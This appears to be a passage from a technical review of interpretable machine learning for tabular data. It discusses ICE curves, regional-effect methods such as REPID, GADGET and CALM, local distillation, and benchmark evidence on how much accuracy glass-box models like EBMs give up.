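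The last condition often fails because one feature works through another. Suppose that in a GAM of blood pressure, the curve for exercise falls by 1 unit per weekly hour and the curve for body weight rises by 0.5 units per kilogram. If each weekly hour of exercise also lowers weight by 2 kilograms, it reduces blood pressure by 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 units in total. The exercise curve shows only the direct effect, which is half of this, because it holds weight fixed. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show direct effects and proposes other plots for total effects, which require the analyst to supply a causal model of how the features influence one another.

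The same issue can arise even for someone who wants to explain only the model. *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"* (Zhao, 2024) gives an example with two features that are independent random signs, each +1 or −1, and a model that outputs x2. The curve for x1 is flat. But if x2 was produced by multiplying x1 by a third random sign, flipping x1 before x2 was produced would have flipped both x2 and the prediction. The data on x1 and x2 look the same whether or not x1 helped to produce x2, so no plot of the model can show whether x1 affects the prediction in this way.

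Zhao concludes that explanations of black boxes are really meaningful only when they are causal. This is right for anyone who wants to act on a curve by changing the feature it describes, but it seems too strong for some other uses. A physician looking for a miscoded missing value, or a lender checking which inputs lowered a score, needs to know what the model does with its inputs and can ignore how the inputs arose.

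Zhao and Hastie tried reading partial dependence curves causally, using data on house prices and air pollution in 506 suburbs of Boston. They assumed that pollution does not affect the other recorded features, such as crime and distance from the centre, and that these features account for all the common causes of pollution and prices. The curves from three black-box models suggested that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where prices drop. Earlier economic work on the same data had assumed a smooth response. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or reflects some unrecorded difference between the suburbs.

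## What happens when one curve per feature is not enough?

Suppose a feature x takes values spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the outcome is 2x in one half of the population and −2x in the other. The best single curve for x averages these two effects and is flat, so a GAM would predict zero for everyone and explain none of the variation, however much data it had. A model with a separate curve for x in each group would explain all of it.

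A GA2M could handle this with a surface for x and the group. The alternative is to keep one-feature curves but allow several per feature. The analyst then has to decide which features need more than one curve and which cases should share a curve.

### Measuring what an average hides

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how a model's prediction for one case changes as one feature varies and the case's other features keep their actual values. Alex Goldstein and colleagues introduced these curves in 2015. For case i and feature x1, the height at value v is

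ICEi(v) = f(v, xi2, ..., xid)

A partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves for all cases. If a model had learned the opening example perfectly, half the ICE curves for x would have a slope of 2 and half a slope of −2, so their average would be flat.

ICE curves can also differ when there is no interaction. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) give the example of an outcome x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2, where the features are independent and range from −1 to 1. A higher x3 raises the ICE curve for x1 without changing its slope. To remove such differences, they subtract each curve's average height from it, which leaves x1 + x1x2. These centred curves average x1, so each differs from the average by the interaction term, x1x2. They also prove that, in general, these differences depend only on interactions involving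 the feature.

The spread of a feature's ICE curves is the square root of the average squared distance between the centred curves and their mean, taken over all cases and all values of the feature. In the opening example, the centred curves are 2v and −2v and their mean is zero, so the squared distance at v is 4v². This averages 4/3 over the range, so the spread is about 1.15. Within group A or group B alone, the spread is zero.

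### Regional curves for a black box

A large spread shows that a feature's effect varies, but not which other features are responsible. One early method grouped ICE curves with similar slopes and then looked for a rule to describe each group. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) found that the resulting groups could still mix very different curves. Their method, REPID, searches directly for conditions on the other features that split the ICE curves into groups of similar curves.

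They illustrate it with artificial data in which the slope of x2 depends on x1 and x3:

| Slope of x2 | x1 at or below 0 | x1 above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x3 = 1 | −8 | 0 |
| x3 = 0 | 8 | 16 |

The four groups are about equally common, so the average slope is 4, which is wrong for all of them. The spread of the slopes, measured as their average squared distance from the mean, is 80. Splitting the cases by x3 gives average slopes of −4 and 12 and reduces the spread within each half to 16. Splitting them by x1 would reduce it only to 64. A tree that minimises the spread would split on x3 first and then split each half on x1, which brings the spread to zero. The analyst can then draw four partial dependence curves, each for a region defined by two simple conditions.

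REPID grows a separate tree for each feature, so someone who wants to read five features may face five different ways of dividing the cases. GADGET, a later method by Herbinger and colleagues, can grow one tree for several features by choosing the split that most reduces their total spread. They prove that if the tree may split on every feature involved in the interactions, enough splits will bring the spread to zero. The model's prediction within each region is then a sum of curves. An interaction that changes gradually could require a great many regions. GADGET also works with accumulated local effects, which are safer when features are correlated.

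One test of GADGET used a small neural network trained on 500 cases in which the slope of x1 was 3 or −3, depending on the sign of x3. The partial dependence curve for x1 was almost flat. GADGET split the data once, near x3 = 0, and this removed nearly all the spread.

*Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) applies regional curves to a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. The sum of one curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions. The curve for the hour of the day had a spread of 96 rentals. The software split the cases into working days and days off, then split working days by year and days off by temperature, which reduced the spread to 55. The network predicted two commuting peaks on working days and one leisure peak on days off. With these regions for the hour and a few for temperature, the curves reproduced 90.2% of the variance.

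An analyst who studies these plots learns most of what the network does and how much the plots leave out. But the network still makes the predictions, so Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies to the 10% the plots don't capture.

### Using regional curves as the model

A model that predicts with the regional curves themselves has no such remainder. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) develops this idea as the conditionally additive local model, or CALM. Its formula is that of a GAM with a choice of curves:

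g(E[y]) = b0 + f1[r1](x1) + ... + fd[rd](xd)

Here r1 is the region a case belongs to for feature x1, and f1[r1] is the curve for x1 in that region. Conditions on the other features determine the region. Each feature has its own regions, and a feature that does not interact with any other feature keeps a single curve.

In a simple CALM of the bicycle data, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am it adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. Temperature also has two curves, one for hours up to 6 and one for later hours, because it affects rentals during the day but barely at night. Humidity has one curve. To predict rentals for a given hour, a person picks the right curve on each plot, reads off one number per feature and adds the numbers up, as with a GAM.

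The two curves for the hour jointly average zero over the data. Centring each one separately would remove any overall difference in level between working days and days off. But joint centring doesn't completely fix the curves' heights, because working day is also a feature with its own contribution. One could raise the hour's working-day curve by 50 everywhere, lower its day-off curve to keep the joint average at zero, and undo both shifts in the contribution of working day. Every prediction would stay the same, but the working-day value at 8 am would become 296. The shifts would not affect changes along a curve, so the working-day curve would still fall by 353 between 8 and 10 am.

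### Finding the regions and fitting the curves

CALM uses a black box to find the regions and then discards it:

1. Train an accurate reference model, by default XGBoost.
2. Measure the spread of each feature's ICE curves in the reference model. For every feature whose spread is at or above the median, grow a tree that splits on the other features. By default the tree may be two splits deep. Each split must reduce the spread by at least 5% and leave at least ten rows on each side.
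3. Choose which trees to keep. Starting from one curve per feature, repeatedly add the tree that most improves a rough additive imitation of the reference model. Stop when no tree would explain at least one more percentage point of the variance in the reference model's predictions.
4. Fit all the curves to the actual outcomes by boosting, using only the rows in a region to update that region's curve.

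The selection in step 3 is necessary because an interaction gives both of its features a large spread. In the age-and-smoking table from the first section, the risks are 1 and 3 for the young and 2 and 8 for the old. A tree for smoking would split on age, since smoking adds 2 for the young and 6 for the old. A tree for age would split on smoking, since being old adds 1 for non-smokers and 5 for smokers. If the four groups are the same size, either tree, combined with a single curve for the other feature, reproduces all four risks. An imitation that used both trees would count the interaction twice. It would predict 2 instead of 1 for young non-smokers and would also be off by 1 for each of the other groups. The errors would be just as large with neither tree. The selection procedure therefore keeps one tree and rejects the other as redundant.

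In step 4, the regions of different features overlap. A row for 10 am on a Saturday updates both the hour's day-off curve and temperature's daytime curve, and each update changes the residuals for the other. The algorithm therefore fits one joint model rather than a separate model for each region. CALM's developers prove that, with squared error and fixed regions, an idealised version of this step converges to the best possible fit.

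The method can only find interactions that the reference model has learned. It may also split on a feature that is merely correlated with the one that matters. For example, if an effect depends on temperature, a tree may split on the season instead. The predictions could be almost as good, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the effect depends on the season.

### Hidden jumps

A feature in a CALM can affect the prediction through its own curves and by moving a case into a different region for another feature. In the bicycle model, the hour defines the regions for temperature and for the year. When the hour goes from 6 to 7, temperature and year both switch to different curves, and the prediction jumps by an amount that does not appear in the hour's own curve.

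CALM's plots mark such places with a dotted line and an arrow showing the direction of the jump. The jump between 6 and 7 am is always upwards, but it ranges from 36 to 334 rentals, depending on the temperature and the year. It adds to any change in the hour's curve, so if the curve rose by 100 across the line, the prediction would rise by 136 to 434. A reader can confirm that a prediction never falls as a feature increases by checking that all the feature's curves rise and all its arrows point up.

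A reading is exact if it does not cross a dotted line. Moving from 8 to 10 am lowers the prediction by 353 on every working day and raises it by 134 on every day off. In a GA2M fitted to the same data, seven surfaces involve the hour, so the effect of this move also depends on other features. For the middle 90% of working-day rows, the change in the prediction ranges from −430 to −257.

CALM gives a simpler answer here because it allows less variation. If bad weather weakens the morning peak, the GA2M can represent that but this CALM can't. The GA2M also predicted better, with a root mean squared error of 54.8 rentals, compared with 73.7 for a CALM with one split per tree.

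Some jumps come only from the sharp edges between regions. Suppose the outcome is x1 × x2, with independent features spread evenly from −1 to 1. The true slope of x1 equals x2, so it changes gradually. With one split, CALM would give x1 a slope of −0.5 when x2 is negative and +0.5 when it is positive. For a case with x1 = 1, the prediction would jump by 1 as x2 crossed zero, although the true outcome does not jump there. These two curves explain 75% of the variance. Four curves explain about 94% and eight explain about 98%, with smaller jumps but more of them.

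### Counting the curves

A tree of depth 2 has up to four regions, so a CALM with 20 features could have up to 80 curves. If the four regions contain similar numbers of rows, each curve is fitted to about a quarter of the data.

| Maximum depth | Curves per feature | Most curves for 20 features | Most curves if only half the features get trees | Rows per curve, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
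| 0 (a GAM) | 1 | 20 | 20 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 40 | 30 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 80 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 8 | 160 | 90 | 1,250 |

The fourth column reflects the default rule that only features at or above the median spread can have a tree. The last column applies to features with a full tree and balanced regions.

With 20 features and four curves each, a model has 80 curves but 4²⁰, or about a trillion, ways to pick one curve per feature. Fitting a separate GAM for each combination would be impossible, but CALM reuses each curve in every combination it belongs to. Understanding a single case still requires only 20 curves, though an auditor checking the whole model may have to inspect all 80.

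Smaller regions also make the curves noisier. Suppose n outcomes determine the height of a curve at some point, half of them from each of two groups. The true heights for the groups are δ above and δ below the average, and the outcomes have noise with standard deviation s. A shared curve then has an expected squared error of δ² + s²/n for each group. Separate curves remove the δ², but each has only n/2 outcomes, so the expected squared error becomes 2s²/n. Splitting reduces this error only if δ is greater than s/√n. With 100 outcomes and a standard deviation of 10, the groups' true heights must be more than 2 apart.

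CALM's default rules do not make this comparison. They measure each tree's spread and benefit on the reference model's predictions for the training data, so a split can also reflect noise that the reference model has memorised, especially when the dataset is small. On a dataset of 106 appendicitis patients, CALM added 7.8 curves on average and reached 84.1% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for an EBM without pair terms. On another with 349 rows, it added 7.4 curves and reached 86.5%, compared with 89.4%. Both differences are within the variation between test folds, so they show that the rules can add curves without improving accuracy, but not that the extra curves did harm.

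### Results on real and artificial data

CALM's developers tested it on 14 regression and 10 classification datasets, using five-fold cross-validation and the same settings throughout. They counted a difference as a win only if it exceeded the larger of the two models' standard deviations across folds.

| Comparison | Regression: wins, draws, losses | Classification: wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|
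| CALM against an EBM without pairs | 8, 6, 0 | 3, 7, 0 |
| CALM against an EBM with pairs | 1, 5, 8 | 0, 7, 3 |

CALM added about eight curves to a GAM on average (8.2 in regression and 7.9 in classification), far fewer than the theoretical maximum. The EBM with pairs, a GA2M, added 14.3 surfaces in regression and 15.2 in classification, partly because its setting fixed their number at about 0.9 per feature. CALM therefore usually adds less to a GAM than the EBM with pairs does, but it is often less accurate.

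Part of the gap between GAMs and black boxes remains too. On the datasets where XGBoost clearly beat the GAM, CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap in regression and 31% in classification. The regression figure covers 12 datasets and varies widely, with the middle half between 8% and 55%. The classification figure comes from only five. Deeper trees did better:

| Maximum depth | Median gap closed, regression | Median gap closed, classification | Error on bicycle data |
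|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 73.7 |
| 2 | 37% | 31% | 62.4 |
| 3 | 49% | 41% | 56.7 |

On the bicycle data, the EBM without pairs had an error of 100.2, compared with 39.4 for XGBoost. CALM overtook the EBM with pairs at depth 4, where CALM's error was 52.5 but a feature can have 16 curves. The easily read plot with two curves for the hour comes from the depth-1 model, while the headline results come from depth 2, where the hour has four curves. CALM's developers accept that eight curves are too many to read at a glance.

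The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On the task of predicting which customers would leave a company, CALM added about 12 curves and raised accuracy from 88.7% to 95.8%, almost equal to XGBoost's 95.9%. On household energy use, it added about 35 curves but reduced the error only from 83.8 to 82.9, within the variation between folds. On data from a power plant, it added none and remained a GAM, although pair terms reduced the error from 3.65 to 3.39. The interactions there may have been too small individually for any tree to pass the one-point threshold.

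Three artificial datasets of 1,000 rows show which kinds of interaction suit CALM. The table gives the share of variance that each model explained on held-out data.

| How the effect varies | GAM | GA2M | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 follows one of two curves, depending on the sign of x2 | 0.731 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| x3 follows one of four curves, depending on the signs of x1 and x2 | 0.476 | 0.711 | 0.990 |
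| The effect of x2 is multiplied by a smooth function of x3 | 0.531 | 0.972 | 0.958 |

The four-curve example involves three features at once, so two-feature surfaces can only approximate it, while CALM needs just one two-level tree. In the smooth example, CALM divided x3 into four ranges and did almost as well as the GA2M. The datasets with two and four curves have exactly the structure that CALM assumes, so they show that its algorithm can recover such regions when they exist, but not that real data often have them.

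### Stability and reading

We can learn little about the world from regions that change whenever the data change slightly. CALM's developers refitted the model on five overlapping parts of each dataset and compared the trees for all 376 features. For 77% of the features, either all five models split the feature or none did. For 71%, the five trees used the same features throughout. When the same rule recurred, its cut-off was also fairly stable, with a median variation of 0.08 standard deviations of the feature that the rule used.

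These figures overstate how consistent the splits are, because they count "no split" as agreement, and the median rule prevents about half the features from having a tree. If half were never split in any refit, 77% agreement overall would mean only 54% agreement among the rest, and 71% would mean 42%. A region that appears in one fitted CALM could therefore easily be missing from the next, so an analyst should refit the model several times before drawing conclusions from a region.

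The developers also tested whether people could read the plots. They asked 25 people, 13 of whom rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning, about the effect of the hour on bicycle rentals. Each person answered using a CALM's curves and using a GA2M's main curve and heat maps. They got 54% of the answers right with the CALM and 34% with the GA2M. The largest difference was on the question of how many hours it would take for the prediction to fall by 50 rentals, which 40% answered correctly with the CALM and 12% with the GA2M. The 13 more experienced participants got 65.4% of all answers right with the CALM and 30.8% with the GA2M.

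The study's design makes the comparison less reliable. All participants saw CALM first and practised on an artificial CALM, but they had no similar practice for the GA2M. Seeing the GA2M second might have helped them, since they already knew the subject, or hurt them, since they might have been tired. No group saw the models in the opposite order, so these effects can't be separated from the effect of the plots. The real-data scores also rest on only two questions about one feature. Even if those scores are accurate, 54% means that participants misread CALM's plots nearly half the time, although they had scored 83.2% on the practice questions.

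### One linear model for every case

The extreme version of this approach gives every case its own model. Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, fit a new linear regression for each prediction using a black-box "teacher". The regression is usually a lasso, which penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero.

For each new case, the method first looks for training cases that the teacher considers similar in outcome. A training case gets a weight proportional to exp(−d), where

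d = (teacher's prediction for the training case − its prediction for the new case)² / variance of the teacher's predictions

A training case whose prediction is one standard deviation from the new case's gets about 37% of the weight of a case with the same prediction, and a case two standard deviations away gets about 2%. The method also adds an artificial row, the new case with the teacher's prediction as its outcome. This anchor pulls the linear model towards the teacher. The pull is stronger when the teacher outperforms an ordinary lasso by a wider margin and when there are fewer similar cases. If the teacher does not predict better than the lasso in cross-validation, the method uses the same lasso for every case.

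Craig and colleagues predicted the fuel economy of cars from eight features, with the foundation model TabPFN as the teacher. They trained on 235 cars and fitted a separate model for each of the 157 test cars.

| Model | Average squared error | Square root, in miles per gallon |
|---|---|---|
| One lasso for all cars | 10.81 | 3.29 |
| Local distillation | 5.59 | 2.36 |
| TabPFN, the teacher | 5.25 | 2.29 |

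For a typical car, the weights were equivalent to using 141 training cars equally, and the anchor counted for as much as about 24 of those. The local models used the number of cylinders mainly for the least efficient cars and engine displacement mainly for the most efficient, while the single lasso used neither feature. On 17 benchmark datasets, local distillation recovered a median of 94% of TabPFN's improvement over the lasso.

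Each of these models is easy to read. For one car with a predicted 23.7 miles per gallon, the model is a sum of seven weighted features, of which car weight and model year matter most. To show which parts to trust, Craig and colleagues added random noise to the fitting problem 100 times and counted how often each feature stayed in the model. Car weight stayed every time, the number of cylinders 75% of the time and horsepower 70%.

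However, the weights are not feature effects in the GAM sense. If the car were heavier, TabPFN would make a different prediction, other training cars would count as similar, and the method would fit a new linear model, so the old model's weight on heaviness does not show how the final prediction would change.

Grouping cases by predicted outcome can also mix opposite effects. In the opening example, a perfect teacher predicts 1 for a new case in group A with x = 0.5. It also predicts 1 for cases in group B with x = −0.5, so they count as equally similar. Every training case in one group has a counterpart in the other with the opposite x, the same outcome and the same weight. Apart from the influence of the anchor, the local model would therefore give x a slope of zero, although the true slope for this case is 2. The model's prediction could still be nearly right.

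Craig and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in simulations with known slopes. For two of the features, the correlation between the estimated and true slopes was 0.63 to 0.79. For the third relevant feature, it was 0.14 to 0.34. That feature's slope depended on the difference between the other two, and cases with very different slopes could have similar predicted outcomes.

The number of models is a further obstacle. The 157 cars have up to 1,256 weights among them. Craig and colleagues predicted the activity of the gene BRCA1 in 215 breast cancer patients from 17,322 other genes. The median patient's model used 94 genes, so reading every model would mean reading roughly 20,000 weights. Keeping only the genes that remained in more than 90% of the noisy refits reduced the median to 15. For at least one patient, the weights on the training patients were equivalent to using only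 three of them, and the anchor counted for roughly 80% as much as all the training data.

To make the collection manageable, Craig and colleagues grouped cases with similar models, sorting the cars into three groups and the patients into five. They used the noisy refits to check which cases reliably belonged together. Three groups of cars are few enough to describe, but a group's summary is again an average that may not fit its members. Craig and colleagues did not test whether people could use the groups or the individual models. An auditor can inspect all of a CALM's curves before anyone relies on it, but cannot do the same with local distillation, because it creates a new model for each new patient at the time of prediction.

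## How much accuracy does a glass-box model give up?

Arguments about the accuracy of glass-box models often mix three claims that need different kinds of support. One is the mathematical claim that if one class of models contains another, the best model in the larger class fits the training data at least as well as the best in the smaller. Boosted trees with enough leaves can reproduce any EBM, so restricting a model to curves and pair tables can never improve the best possible fit to the training data.

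A restricted model can match or beat a flexible one on new data, because a flexible model has more numbers to estimate. When least squares fits p numbers to n rows whose outcomes have noise variance s², estimation adds about p × s²/n to the average squared error. With 20 yes/no features, an additive model has 21 numbers, and adding a term for each of the 190 pairs brings the total to 211. With 1,000 rows, estimating the pair terms adds about 19% of the noise variance to the average squared error, so including them helps only if the interactions explain more than that. With 100,000 rows, it adds about 0.19%.

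The remaining claim is that one fitted glass-box model, such as an EBM with certain settings, predicts worse than one fitted rival. The restriction, the fitting algorithm or the amount of tuning may be the cause. Benchmarks can settle how models compare on new data, at least for the datasets they include, but they can't confirm or refute the mathematical claim.

### Studies that find little or no cost

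*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites earlier work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of far more complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets. The paper recommends starting with linear models or trees, then trying GAMs and finally black boxes, and measuring the gain at each step. Rudin and colleagues make the stronger claim that most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data.

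Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with five black boxes (random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost and two types of neural network), as well as with linear models and single decision trees. They used twenty datasets, half for regression and half for yes/no classification, and searched extensively for good settings, which took 68,500 training runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data. This is a modest conclusion. A strict trade-off would mean that interpretable models always perform worse, so a few datasets on which a GAM performs as well as the black boxes are enough to refute it.

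Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested their model CoGA2M, a GA2M made of splines, on the 300 datasets of the TALENT benchmark. For each feature and each pair of features, CoGA2M combines splines with 4, 16 and 64 knots (the points at which a spline can change shape), so it can follow both broad trends and fine detail. It came 11th of 29 methods in regression and 7th of 32 in classification, both with two categories and with more. It used the same settings on every dataset, while many of its rivals were tuned.

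CoGA2M is a strong result for the GA2M formula, but few people would want to read the model. With 20 features it has 190 surfaces, and Dimitriadis and colleagues found that some of its curves and surfaces bend sharply where no data justify it.

### The cardiovascular audit

The most detailed case that glass-box models are as accurate as black-box models comes from a single large dataset. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) used a 2022 American health survey to predict which of 442,067 respondents had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack. About 5.7% had. The AUC reported for published models of this survey is usually near 0.89, and all ten models in the paper's audit reached that level with the full set of features.

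However, two of the features were a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan. Doctors often make that diagnosis or order that scan because of the heart disease the model is supposed to detect. Without these two features, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05, more than ten times the largest difference between any two models.

| Model | AUC without the two features |
|---|---|
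| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8440 |
| CatBoost | 0.8439 |
| Neural network | 0.8432 |
| EBM | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | 0.8430 |
| LightGBM | 0.8428 |
| Logistic regression with splines | 0.8407 |
| Random forest | 0.8407 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 |
| TabPFN v2 (foundation model) | 0.8395 |

Bin Tareaf and colleagues had decided in advance to treat an AUC deficit of less than 0.005 as unimportant, and by that standard the EBM was no worse than any of the other nine models. The EBM also scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 1,153.8 seconds on a graphics processor. This difference matters to an agency that repeatedly scores a whole population, but hardly matters for a single patient, because TabICL averages 13 milliseconds per person.

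The margin of 0.005 is too wide to separate the models on this task. All ten score within 0.0045 of each other, so even plain logistic regression is within the margin of the best. The EBM gave up almost no accuracy here, mainly because flexible models could improve very little on simple ones.

The EBM and XGBoost also made similar errors across groups. With a threshold chosen to detect about 85% of heart attacks overall, both models' detection rates were about 13 percentage points lower for women than for men. Deleting every EBM term that involved sex still left a gap of about 4 points, because other features carry some of the same information. Deleting those terms and adjusting the intercept for each sex reduced the gap to about 1 point, while the share of healthy people correctly cleared fell from 67.9% to 66.4%. Using separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well and doesn't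 require access to the model's structure.

### Tabular foundation models as rivals

The audit is the only study above that clearly compares a glass-box model with tabular foundation models, which have recently overtaken boosted trees. Developers train most of these foundation models on artificial tables. To make a table, a program draws a random network of causes and effects, generates columns from it, and picks one column as the outcome.

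Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the original TabPFN handled 1,000 rows and that TabPFN-3 handles a million, if there are no more than 200 features. In classification, TabPFN-3's last step computes the predicted probability as a weighted average of the training labels, with more weight on rows that the network treats as similar to the new one. But a network with 53 million parameters produces those weights, so the simple last step doesn't make the model readable.

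### The gap on TabArena

The broadest evidence that glass-box models give up accuracy comes from *TabArena*, a public leaderboard that includes both EBMs and foundation models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, 38 for classification and 13 for regression. They removed several kinds of dataset, including duplicates, artificial data, data extracted from images and data whose target nobody would really want to predict. Only 39 of the 300 datasets in the collection behind TALENT met their criteria.

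For most methods, Erickson and colleagues try the default settings and 200 random alternatives, and use cross-validation to choose among them. They also test ensembles, which combine the predictions of models with different settings. The EBM's developers supplied its range of settings, so a careless set-up is unlikely to explain its results.

TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. Two methods in effect play a game on each dataset, and the one with the lower error wins. If A and B are the ratings of two methods, the first method's expected win rate is

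1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss, or an expected win rate of about 91%. A random forest with default settings always has a rating of 1,000.

Other developers keep adding methods to the leaderboard. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) prints the full leaderboard as of October 2026. It had 99 entries because many methods appear with several kinds of tuning. In the table below, the EBM and LightGBM are the tuned and ensembled versions. Kumo-Tabular, the foundation model with the highest rating, used its default settings.

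| Datasets | EBM | LightGBM | Kumo-Tabular | LightGBM's expected win rate against the EBM | Kumo-Tabular's expected win rate against the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 51 | 1,254 | 1,410 | 1,957 | 71% | 98% |
| 38 classification | 1,302 | 1,416 | 1,920 | 66% | 97% |
| 13 regression | 1,150 | 1,514 | 2,395 | 89% | 99.9% |

Foundation models fill the first 19 places, LightGBM is 25th and the EBM is 58th. The EBM's rating is 114 points below LightGBM's in classification and 365 points below in regression. The regression gap is uncertain, because it is based on only 13 datasets and the error bar on the EBM's rating extends about 190 points downwards.

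The EBM is weak in regression only compared with black boxes. When Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods, EBMs did best in regression along with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. On TabArena, tuned and ensembled linear models have a regression rating of only 435, more than 700 points below the EBM. Most of this gap comes from the linear models' straight lines and lack of interactions, not from the need to be readable.

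Even the EBM's rating of 1,254 may slightly overstate the accuracy of glass-box models, because it comes from an ensemble of several EBMs. Averaging additive regression models gives another additive model, although it may have more pair terms. But averaging the probabilities from several EBM classifiers doesn't give a sum of curves on the log-odds scale, so the ensemble is no longer strictly a glass box. Without ensembling, the tuned EBM's rating is 1,220.

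### From win rates to errors

A method can have a high win rate with only slightly lower error, because Elo doesn't account for the size of each win. If one method's error is 10 on every dataset and a rival's is 9.99, the rival wins every time with an error only 0.1% lower.

TabArena therefore also reports improvability, which Prior Labs describes as how much worse a model is than the best model for each dataset. It is the average over datasets of

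(model's error − lowest error of any method) / model's error

For AUC, the error is 1 minus the AUC. If the EBM's AUC is 0.875 and the best method's is 0.900, the EBM's improvability is (0.125 − 0.100)/0.125 = 20%, meaning that switching to the best method would remove a fifth of the error.

| Datasets | EBM | LightGBM | Kumo-Tabular | LightGBM's error compared with the EBM's | Kumo-Tabular's error compared with the EBM's |
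|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 51 | 20.6% | 17.1% | 4.4% | 4% lower | 17% lower |
| 38 classification | 22.1% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 3% lower | 17% lower |
| 13 regression | 16.4% | 10.6% | 0.7% | 7% lower | 16% lower |

The last two columns are rough conversions that assume a dataset on which each method has its average improvability. By these estimates, LightGBM's 71% win rate reflects a difference in error of only about 4%. Kumo-Tabular's advantage is larger, at about 17%. For an EBM with an AUC of 0.850, removing that much of the error would raise the AUC to about 0.875. That difference is too large to ignore, but whether it justifies a black box depends on the application.

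### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which black-box models each study used for comparison. Kruschel and colleagues included random forests, which have a lower TabArena rating than the EBM even after tuning and ensembling (1,173 against 1,254), as well as XGBoost and CatBoost, which have higher ratings (1,359 and 1,400). The cardiovascular audit used the original TabICL, which is rated 1,405 on TabArena's classification datasets, slightly below LightGBM and more than 500 points below Kumo-Tabular. Bin Tareaf and colleagues themselves warn that newer foundation models may behave differently.

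The gap in accuracy also depends on tuning. With default settings, the EBM rates slightly higher than LightGBM, at 1,192 to 1,184. Tuning and ensembling add 227 points to LightGBM's rating but only 63 to the EBM's, so studies that tune both models thoroughly will tend to find a gap that is absent with default settings. CatBoost is well ahead of the EBM even without tuning, with a default rating of 1,361.

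The measure of success also differs. In the audit, the EBM's AUC was 0.157 short of perfect, so the margin of 0.005 is about 3% of its error. LightGBM's average advantage in classification on TabArena is roughly the same size and gives it about two wins in three. Bin Tareaf and colleagues' standard would treat that advantage as negligible, but not a gap as large as the EBM's average deficit to Kumo-Tabular, which would be about 0.027 on the audit's data.

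Regression seems to be harder for EBMs than classification, for several plausible reasons that TabArena does not test. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so missing an interaction doesn't lower it if the model still ranks the cases correctly. The root mean squared error, which TabArena uses for regression, penalises every error in the predicted amount. Modelling log-odds can also remove part of an interaction, as the smoking example in the first section showed. In regression, an additive model of house prices needs an interaction term to multiply floor area by price per square metre, unless the analyst models the logarithm of the price.

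*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose accuracy where interactions among many features dominate. It also notes that they remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Even CALM, which can represent some of these interactions, closed only about a third of the gap between a GAM and XGBoost.

TabArena covers only tasks for which a random split into training and test rows is appropriate, and nobody improves the features during the comparison. Cheng and colleagues also give results for BeyondArena, which has 142 datasets and includes tasks in which the test rows come from a later time or from different groups. The best foundation model leads LightGBM by 279 points on BeyondArena and by 547 on TabArena. The two collections differ in other ways too, so the kind of split may not be the reason for the smaller lead. BeyondArena's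 leaderboard doesn't include EBMs.

### Noise and the Rashomon set

Noise may explain why ten very different models performed almost identically in the cardiovascular audit but similar models spread widely on TabArena. Rudin's argument that noisy problems tend to have good simple models draws on earlier theory. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class F as all models f in F for which

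L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

Here L is the average error on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is a margin that the analyst chooses. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to the set.

A large ratio makes it likely that a good simple model exists. Suppose, for example, that 1% of the models in a large class are good, and that 300 simple models are drawn at random from the class. The chance that at least one of the 300 is good is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If only one model in a million were good, the same chance would require about three million simple models.

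Simple models are not really scattered at random, so Semenova and colleagues use an approximation argument, as does Rudin's reply to Breiman. It assumes that every model in the large class has a simple model within some distance of it, and that the Rashomon set contains at least one model along with everything within that distance of it. The set must then contain a simple model. The argument fails if the simple class cannot come close enough, as with the one-curve-per-feature models in the example that opens the previous section.

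Noise helps by shrinking the differences between models' error rates. Suppose a complex model misclassifies 10% of cases and a simple one 15%. If 30% of the recorded outcomes then flip at random, the complex model's error rate becomes 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 34%, and the simple model's 36%. The gap falls from 5 points to 2, so with θ set at 3 points, the simple model enters the Rashomon set only when the outcomes are noisy. Its improvability falls even more sharply, from 33% to about 6%.

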